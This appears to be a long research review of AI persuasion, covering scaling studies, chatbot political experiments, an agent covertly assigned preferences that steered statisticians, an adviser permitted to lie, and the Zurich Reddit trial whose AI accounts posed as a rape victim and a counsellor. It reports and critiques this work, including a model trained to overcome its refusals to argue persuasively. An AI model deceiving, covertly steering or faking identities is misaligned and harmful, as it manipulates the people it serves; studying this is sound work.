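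Larger models were more persuasive mostly because they more often wrote something coherent that stayed on the subject. When the researchers adjusted for this, the relationship between size and persuasiveness disappeared, according to an account from Bocconi University, where one of them worked. The best models already wrote a readable, relevant 200-word argument almost every time, so they had little room to improve in this respect.

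Capability still matters after that adjustment, because coherence is itself a product of capability. The adjustment suggests that capability helps until a model can do the task properly, and models mastered 200-word messages early. They might go on improving for longer at conversation, which is harder. An AI talking with the undecided resident has to remember what she said about her mother, answer objections it did not expect and avoid contradicting itself. In their later experiments with conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

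A logarithmic relationship can still produce steady growth if developers keep multiplying the computing power. If computing power grew tenfold every two years, that trend would add 1.6 points every two years. But it would take about 300 times as much computing power to add 4 points, which is roughly what the AI lost in the expert trial when the researchers limited its speed and length. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

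### Newer models in conversation

Parameter counts and computing power are imperfect measures of capability, because better training can make a model more capable without making it larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared recent models directly. The first experiment, in August 2025, tested four models on 12,988 Americans. The second, that November, tested newer models from three of the four developers on 6,157 Americans. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

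In August, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5, Chen, Kalla and others had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

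The comparison with videos is weak evidence for that conclusion. A video of that length fits about 150 words at most, while the typical chatbot wrote 614. The ranking of the models also doesn't follow capability closely. Claude was the most persuasive overall in both experiments and Grok 4 the least, even though Grok 4's developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge.

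The raw effects in August and November are not comparable, because in August everyone heard the same side of an issue, while in November the chatbot always argued against the participant's view. But Grok 4 was tested both times, so it can serve as a baseline. The next table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many percentage points larger the effect of each developer's model was than Grok's.

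| Developer | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November | Immigration, August | Immigration, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | −1.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Every newer model did better against Grok than its predecessor had. Chance could explain any one of these gains, since those for the minimum wage have standard errors of about 2.5 points. The six gains also aren't independent, because they all depend on how Grok did. If Grok happened to be less persuasive to the November participants, every lead would have grown. Still, the table is more consistent with a modest gain from one generation to the next than with no gain.

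Even if the gain in persuasion is real, it might not come from better reasoning. The typical chatbot wrote 757 words in November, 23% more than in August, while participants wrote 68 words both times. Newer models also tend to know more, and their developers train them differently.

Chen and colleagues instructed half of the chatbots to persuade by using information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, and told the rest only to persuade. The instruction made no clear difference across all models, but its effect varied greatly from model to model. Differences in training may explain this variation.

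| Model in November | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of any model under one instruction and the smallest under the information instruction. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information instruction in August, so this is probably not a fluke. Which model persuades best therefore depends partly on how each model responds to a particular sentence in its instructions, which has little to do with intelligence.

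These results also weaken the case that information is what makes AI persuasive. When another AI rated the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were most strongly linked to persuasion, and GPT-5 made many of them when told only to persuade. But a chatbot may suggest such a call because the person has already been persuaded. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about all their strategy ratings.

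### Training a small model on arguments

A developer can also change a model's training while keeping its size fixed. In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reported an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They started from a version that somebody had already altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

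1. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it still refused to write persuasively and this training overcame the refusals.
2. They trained it further on pairs of claims and arguments from a persuasion study that Anthropic had published.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers more, and trained it to prefer the more successful one. This is called preference optimisation.

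After each stage, the model wrote texts tailored to what participants had said about themselves. GPT-4 wrote a fourth set, and a control group read neutral texts. Each of the 835 American participants read texts on ten political questions and rated their opinion before and after each one.

| Text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
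| Llama after training on arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The small model also beat the far larger GPT-4 by about half a standard deviation. Taken at face value, these results mean a developer can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it more intelligent, since a collection of short arguments is unlikely to teach a model to reason.

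The result for GPT-4 is hard to trust, though. In other experiments, models of its class have written persuasive messages. A supplementary analysis in the same paper also puts GPT-4 about 0.13 ahead of the neutral text for people with a typical starting opinion, although their averages are almost identical. The gain from training on arguments is more reliable, because it is about the same in both analyses.

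Even that gain may come from restored coherence. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may ramble, and practice on well-organized arguments would help it stay on topic again. Coherence also explained most of the differences between large and small models in the single-message study. If this explanation is right, it would also explain why a similar approach, training on 9,000 persuasive conversations, had no detectable effect in the British experiments, since those models could already hold a conversation.

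Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister the study, and readers could not reply. They also reused data from the previous training stage for preference training, so the model had little new to learn from it.

### Reasoning before a reply

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. If better reasoning improves persuasion, these models should persuade better with this reasoning turned on.

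In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by having one AI model try to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. When the persuader reasoned first but kept its reasoning hidden, its success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reasoning left conflicting material in the message. A model that works out the right answer may be less able to argue consistently for the wrong one.

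Persuaders succeeded much more often when the target was shown the reasoning, but apparently not because of its logic. In one set of tests, they succeeded 46% of the time without the reasoning and 66% with it. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the rate to 62%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 71%. A person would probably stop reading a page of padding, so this effect may be limited to AI targets.

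The target's ability mattered more than the persuader's. Weaker target models were persuaded more often, and targets that reasoned before answering were more likely to keep their correct answers. More capable persuaders did little better than less capable ones. However, the persuaders were arguing against known facts, and their ability may matter more when there are good arguments on both sides.

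There seems to be no comparable experiment on people. One would be useful because speed can improve reasoning. An AI that reasons no better than a debater at each step could still work through far more steps in the 92 seconds he needs to type a reply. It could try several answers to the resident's question about shops, look for the weak point in each and send the best.

### Guessing what people hide

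A more capable AI might also be better at reading the person it is talking to. In December 2026, AISI described a guessing game that tests a similar skill. In 5,060 conversations, a player hid a personal fact, and human judges and 35 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 tried to guess it.

A model that guesses well might tailor its arguments to each person more accurately, but that would add little if the same arguments persuade nearly everyone. Better scores from newer models would therefore be evidence that they read people better, but not that they are more persuasive. An AI could work out that the resident is worried about her mother's mobility and still have no good argument against closing the street.

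### What developers have tested

Developers have run their own persuasion tests, and the early results suggested rapid progress. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2024 that persuasiveness rose within model families, and that Claude 3 Opus could match human writers with good instructions.

OpenAI had its models write replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters scored these replies alongside replies from Reddit users. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 38th percentile of the human replies. By the end of 2024, o1, a model that reasoned before answering, scored in the high 80s, so its reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one almost nine times in ten.

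The raters behind this apparently steep rise were scoring performances, like the judges in Llama's debates. A percentile also can't show much further progress once a model beats nearly every amateur. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the models' levels under that framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

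Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction, and its safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm. It bases its tests on the kind of study that Akbulut and colleagues ran. Those nine studies used a single model, so they can't show how persuasion changes across model generations.

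Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a whole covert influence campaign in simulation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. This ranking roughly follows the models' general capability. Capability may matter most in whole campaigns, since they involve planning, dividing up work and adapting when something fails. But the models didn't have to persuade anyone in the simulation in the way they would have to persuade the resident.

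Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. One reason is that a computer can check a mathematical proof, whereas a persuasion test needs thousands of human participants for each new set of models.

### Weak and strong models under the same limits

A cleaner experiment would hold a weak model and a strong one to the same message length and reply speed. Both could use only the same sheet of verified facts, which would remove most of the difference in knowledge. Ideally, both models would come from one developer and have the same final training, and each would get the instruction that suited it best, since GPT-5 and Claude needed different ones. Two more groups of participants would talk with the same models without these limits.

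If the strong model lost its lead under the limits, it had probably been winning by writing more and knowing more. If it kept its lead, the likely cause would be reasoning or skill with words, and switching hidden reasoning on and off during the enforced wait would help to separate the two.

The experiment is feasible. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the two models. To detect whether the limits changed the strong model's lead by 2 points, they would need about 3,100 in each of the four groups, or roughly 12,500 people, which is fewer than Chen and colleagues recruited in August 2025 alone.

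## How well targets resist

The undecided resident can resist an AI by keeping her opinion, even if she loses the argument, and people often do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial comparing AI with expert persuaders, 48% of the targets who started out opposed to the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders, depending on the group. About half of the AI's opponents therefore resisted a system that outperforms champion debaters. Expertise, closer scrutiny, a warning or outside help might raise that share.

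### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Professionals working in their own field ought to be hard to steer. In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported an experiment at Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action caused. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advice service for members of an invented farming cooperative. They had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

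On the way, each analyst had to make four choices that had two defensible answers.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms that had enrolled |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |

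A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, it also had to leave the data unaltered and change its mind if they clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts guessed that the agent had an assigned preference.

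The targets chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with 50% by chance. On average, an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This large effect probably comes from few cases. The agent stated its preference first on 77% of the 200 choices, so an analyst could have spoken first on only about 46, and the coin flip would have put the agent on the other side in roughly half of those. The analysts had also formed their opinions about how to weight farms only a few minutes earlier, and such opinions are easier to give up than ones about abortion or the monarchy.

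The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, which its assigned preference shifted by 17 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. By then, each analyst could compare an estimate with the cooperative's target of a 3–4% productivity gain, which left less room for personal preference. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an unplanned analysis by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the preferences assigned for the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who accepts an AI's measure and method may then reach the AI's conclusion through her own sound reasoning.

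Afterwards, most of the analysts remembered their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

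### Persuaded, or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts changed their minds or let the agent decide. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's choice had no obvious reason to regret it. The agent also wrote the code, so letting it continue was easiest. According to KIberblick, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the choices, so many of them may never have had an opinion for the agent to change.

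Their written justifications don't show whether they were persuaded or only went along, because someone who went along and later had to explain why would repeat the same argument as someone who was persuaded. The 60% who abandoned a stated position are better evidence of persuasion, although they too may have decided that the point wasn't worth arguing about.

The agent's knowledge of the data must have encouraged the analysts to defer to it. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and an agent can inspect a whole dataset and run an analysis much faster than a person can. They also had about an hour, and checking every choice would have meant running the analysis both ways, reading more code and finishing late.

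Trusting the agent was sensible in other respects. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who sees an assistant write better code than she does may reasonably trust its advice on method as well, and she can't easily tell that the advice came from a coin flip.

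A follow-up could separate persuasion from deference by giving the same analysts a new dataset a month later, with no agent. Those the agent had persuaded would keep using the methods it had favoured, while those who had deferred to it would return to their old habits. Giving some analysts a week alone with the data beforehand would show how much of the agent's influence came from their lack of time. Another group could work with a human colleague who had studied the data and also had randomly assigned preferences. Without that comparison, the 86% shows how much an AI can influence the person it works for, but not whether it has more influence than a well-prepared colleague would.

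The agent had instructions to take sides, unlike most agents. But when the researchers assigned it no preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent therefore has preferences too, and it will show the same ones with thousands of users.

### What expertise is worth

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how far the analysts followed the agent, according to 凤凰网. With 50 participants, the study could detect only a large difference, and nearly a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in analysis.

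Older research on other professions gives similar results. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices influenced their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, whereas the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

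Expertise seems more useful when there is a mistake to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even if that meant not finishing. A skilled analyst can catch an invalid calculation this way, but will find no error in a choice between two defensible measures.

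A traffic engineer reading the AI's case for keeping the main street open could spot an invented figure. If the AI instead measured success by shop takings and never mentioned road injuries, she would find nothing false, though she might notice the omission if she had thought about injuries before.

Challenging an AI is an unreliable way to check its answers. According to an MIT Sloan article, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's answer to a business problem, the model defended it more strongly the harder they pushed. The article advises people to check an AI's output outside the chat. A resident who asks the AI whether it is sure about the parking figures may just get a longer argument for them.

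Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Other researchers have tried showing people which decisions an agent made without consulting them. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that this reduced deference in two studies but required extra time or mental effort from users. People who use an agent to save time may switch such a feature off.

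### Arguing back

A target can also resist by arguing. In the experiments by Tomaino and Jung, people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that always argued against their starting position. They argued back less, and changed their minds more, when they thought their partner was an AI.

Participants who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed openly less often than those who thought they were talking with a person. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones.

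Tomaino believes that arguing makes people harder to persuade because they have to come up with reasons for what they already think. Similarly, many participants in the timed debates with GPT-4 moved towards the side they had been told to defend.

Three changes reduced or removed the AI's advantage. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, participants argued more and the AI persuaded them less. Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same result. The advantage disappeared when participants read a single message, because they could not argue back whether a human or an AI had written it. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how many points a persuader gains when its target does not argue back.

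This suggests an easy defence. The resident could try to convince the AI that the street should close, and she would rehearse the case for closure as she did so. But this would make her resist good arguments as well as bad ones, so it only helps if she was right to begin with or if the AI is misleading her.

### Labels and warnings

Tomaino's results suggest that, in conversation, a label saying that an AI wrote a message could make people less wary of it. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek that point the same way. Participants read a case against their own position on a policy, such as vaccination. Everyone read the same text, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had.

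People were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share it and look for similar ones, and they felt less hostile towards the other side. They saw AI as better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them.

These participants could not reply to the text, and Tomaino found that AI lost its advantage under that condition. The two results are compatible because Lu and her colleagues measured willingness to listen, while Tomaino measured persuasion. Someone may listen more patiently to an AI without being more persuaded by it. Attributing the message to AI did not make people more resistant in either set of experiments.

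A label about AI authorship also doesn't show the resident who is paying for the chatbot, which is what she most needs to know. If a car park operator is paying, "written by AI" may make the chatbot sound neutral, whereas "paid for by the car park operator" would help her discount what it says appropriately. Even that kind of label may not help much, since a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to what readers chose in the book-shopping experiment.

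General warnings also seem to offer little protection. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and opposing voters in Canada and Poland still moved about 10 points. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so the warning may have prevented a larger shift.

Waiting is more promising, because most of the effect in the expert trial had faded by the follow-up five to ten months later. That doesn't show whether a ten-minute pause would help. A trial could test this by having people rate their opinion straight after the conversation, after ten quiet minutes, or after ten minutes with a search engine. If only the search engine helped, the benefit of reflection would come from checking claims.

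### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a stronger defence by showing people the right answer after each piece of advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. During the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it disagreed with whatever the participant had answered.

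In that first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right before. If it had been wrong all four times, 61% still did. Participants felt least sure about this question, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the AI's influence accounts for only part of the 61%.

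Later experiments ended on questions that participants felt surer about. The paper's summary gives lower rates of persuasion:

| | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Seeing the answers more than halved the influence of the AI that had always been wrong. It also made people more willing to follow the one that had always been right, which a general warning to distrust AI would not do. Without the answers, people could not tell the two apart, and the 10-point gap in favour of the wrong one could be due to chance. The instructions had told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and to think critically.

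Participants also struggled to work out why the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong AI recognised that it made many false statements, but thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken and that somebody had told it to mislead them. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a mistaken adviser may be right about the next question, while one working against the resident will mislead her whenever that serves its aims.

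People who said on a standard questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard resisted best. The AI did better with true answers than with false ones only when participants had been very confident in their own first answer. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

People can rarely look up the right answer to a real decision. The resident will not learn whether the AI was right about the shops until long after the vote, and even then a new supermarket or a recession could explain their takings. Testing the AI on something she knows well, such as the bus routes near her house, may not protect her, because it could answer those questions perfectly to earn her trust and still mislead her about parking.

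### An AI on the target's side

If a persuader's AI gets its advantage from speed and information, an AI working for the resident could have the same advantage. It could check the figures from six towns in seconds, point out that they all come from one consultant and find the study that the other AI left out. This symmetry argument is strong in principle. A listener's AI does not have to write as much as the persuader's, either. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Asking it to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 with no detectable loss of effect, and belief still fell by about 14 points. Barring it from using evidence and reasoned counterargument made it about 7 points less effective.

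Costello and colleagues came close to testing two opposed AIs when they followed a misleading conversation with a corrective one. But the researchers started the second conversation and told participants that the first AI had deceived them. The resident would have to think to ask for a second opinion, and nobody would tell her which AI to believe.

The protection people get from their own AI shrinks quickly when many of them don't consult it or don't believe it. Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented numbers, that the persuader's AI moves people by 13 points and that a listener's own AI can undo 80% of this if she consults it and believes it. If half of the people consult theirs, and 70% of those believe it, the average reduction is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28%, which leaves more than 9 of the 13 points. If everybody consulted theirs and 70% still believed it, fewer than 6 points would remain.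 An assistant that checked claims automatically would therefore protect many more people than an equally good one that waited for a question.

She also has to tell which AI is on her side, and her impression of how helpful it is will barely assist her. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of people who discussed purchases with the neutral adviser called it helpful, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). So did 86.8% and 78.9% of those with the two manipulative advisers. Suppose the resident thinks there is an even chance that an adviser is neutral, and then finds it helpful. By Bayes's rule, her confidence that it is neutral should rise only to

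0.975 / (0.975 + 0.868) = 0.53.

With the lower of the two manipulative figures, it would rise to 0.55.

People may also fail to notice that their AI is the weaker one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, AI agents traded on people's behalf. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by Claude Haiku, a smaller model, got worse prices than those represented by Claude Opus. Yet both groups rated their deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus. Of 28 people who had used both models, 17 preferred their experience with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that would often arise by chance. A car park operator with a large budget could use the better model for its chatbot, and the resident might never know that her own chatbot had missed something.

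An assistant can be capable and loyal and still represent its user badly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design AI agents to answer for them. The agents matched their views well in some scenarios and poorly in others, and gave more uniform answers than the people did. The paper warns that taking part in the design may lead people to trust the agents too much. An assistant would also serve its user badly if it only defended what they already believed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants had to argue against their own opinion while a chatbot argued for it. Hearing a knowledgeable AI defend their real view seemed to discourage them from reconsidering it.

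A second AI is also a poor check if it resembles the first. Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent made the same choices in 91% of runs when left to itself, so two advisers built on one model might agree because they share its preferences. If the resident counted them as two independent opinions, she would make the same mistake as the judge who treated ten witnesses as ten independent sources. An assistant from a different developer would be safer, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same things.

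Even a good assistant may protect the resident only while she is using it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in false stories but did not give them a lasting ability to spot new ones. If the resident relied on her assistant to check the parking figures, she would need it again to check the next leaflet.

A trial could test the whole argument by giving every participant the same persuasive AI and varying the help they get against it: none, a neutral assistant they can choose to open, an assistant that interrupts when it finds a doubtful claim, or a second AI that openly argues the opposite case. The persuasive AI should be right for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. Otherwise, a defence that made people ignore everything it said would look as good as one that helped them tell when it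 was right.

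## Persuasion by AI outside experiments

People in experiments have agreed to listen, usually for money. Outside experiments, an AI has to get someone's attention before its speed or knowledge can help it, and people can ignore its message as easily as a leaflet. Evidence from forums, elections and everyday chats is more realistic but harder to interpret, because researchers seldom decide at random who hears from the AI.

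### Four months on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the opinion forum whose posts OpenAI had used in its own tests. A poster who finds a comment convincing awards it a symbol called a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned abstract, describes how the accounts worked:

1. An AI filter chose new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events.
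2. A computer randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. One saw only the post. Another also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The last was a copy of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
3. The assigned version wrote 16 draft replies, and another AI picked the best through a knockout tournament.
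4. A researcher checked the winning reply, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

| Commenter | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal data | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
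| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | |

The last column compares each version's success rate with the rates of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than it appears in the table, because the researchers randomly assigned posts only among the versions of the AI. The human comments came from the forum's ordinary traffic, and many people probably wrote theirs quickly. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were no longer there. If people tended to delete posts when nobody had persuaded them, excluding those posts would have raised the AI's success rate.

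Counting deltas per comment is cruder but avoids this problem. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in all and received 137 deltas, or 7.7 per 100 comments. This is still nearly three times the human rate, and it probably understates the AI's success, since many of those comments must have been follow-up replies to the same people.

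Replying sooner does not explain the AI's lead, which remained when the researchers adjusted for how soon each comment appeared. The accounts also waited before posting. But speed let the AI write 16 replies and post only the one the judge chose. If the quality of the drafts followed a bell curve and the judge always chose the best, the posted reply would on average be 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical draft. Few people would take an afternoon to write 16 replies to a stranger, though an equally intelligent person could.

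Personal data made no clear difference, as in the larger British experiments. The version trained on successful comments did about half as well as the others, but it used only GPT-4o while the others used three models, so the training may not explain the gap.

The AI also lied about who it was. Linch lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. He finds these lies more telling than the percentiles, because people who use AI to manipulate others will not follow a university's rules. Readers could not check the identities, and a false identity could make an ordinary argument much stronger on a forum where personal experience counts as evidence. The researchers did not compare how persuasive the AI was with and without such claims, so we don't know how much the claims contributed.

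The university's ethics committee had approved the trial, but the researchers never asked the forum's users for permission (All Things Considered, *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI*, 2025). The researchers then told the moderators what they had done, and the moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million users. Reddit's chief legal officer called the trial an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, 2025). The moderators rejected the excuse that nobody had done such a study before (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). The university then said it would not publish the findings, so outsiders have only the abstract and cannot check the analysis.

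The trial was more natural than most because nobody paid these users to listen. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, whereas the resident has not asked anyone to change her view. A poster can also award a delta to a comment that only makes them reconsider one point.

### Adverts and text messages in the midterms

Far fewer people had asked for arguments in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans then lost heavily. Republican strategists say that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but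 they're probably not going anywhere*).

These adverts are a poor test of persuasion by AI. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), describes Republican adverts that used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. AI generated the picture in such an advert, but a person probably chose the message, and the advert cannot answer a viewer's questions. The count is also broad. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier tally by a university group that tracks political advertising, includes adverts that AI had only "enhanced".

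Spending on AI-generated adverts was also small, at less than 3% of the total for political adverts, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Experiments on conventional adverts had already found tiny effects, and cheaper video would not obviously change that.

Democrats mostly avoided AI adverts and presented their opponents' use of them as a sign of dishonesty, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no label disclosing the use of AI. A Republican advert could therefore have persuaded some viewers while the Democrats' complaints about it put off others, and the election result can't be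 used to measure either effect separately.

Text-message canvassing by AI chatbots is closer to what the experiments tested. Campaigns give a chatbot approved material, and it can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Some of these chatbots mainly record what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used this kind of canvassing, although he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

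According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had replied, and that 10–20% of those had stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia, a partner at a firm that sells the service, gave NPR a higher reply rate of 5–10% in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), and said that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages.

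A low reply rate is weak evidence of how well the AI argues, because in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over only when somebody answers, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whom NPR interviewed. The chatbot therefore had no chance to persuade the 98.3% who ignored that campaign. One Ohio voter, who gets up to five political texts a day, said she had no idea who was behind them, a problem that giving the chatbot more information would not solve.

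The replies also don't show that the chatbots changed any votes. People who text a campaign for an hour may already support it, or may enjoy arguing. To find out whether the chatbot changes votes, a campaign would have to withhold it from a random group of the people who reply and compare how they vote with how the rest vote.

### Why a polling miss reveals little

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing minds late in the election campaign, the side that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans did most of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

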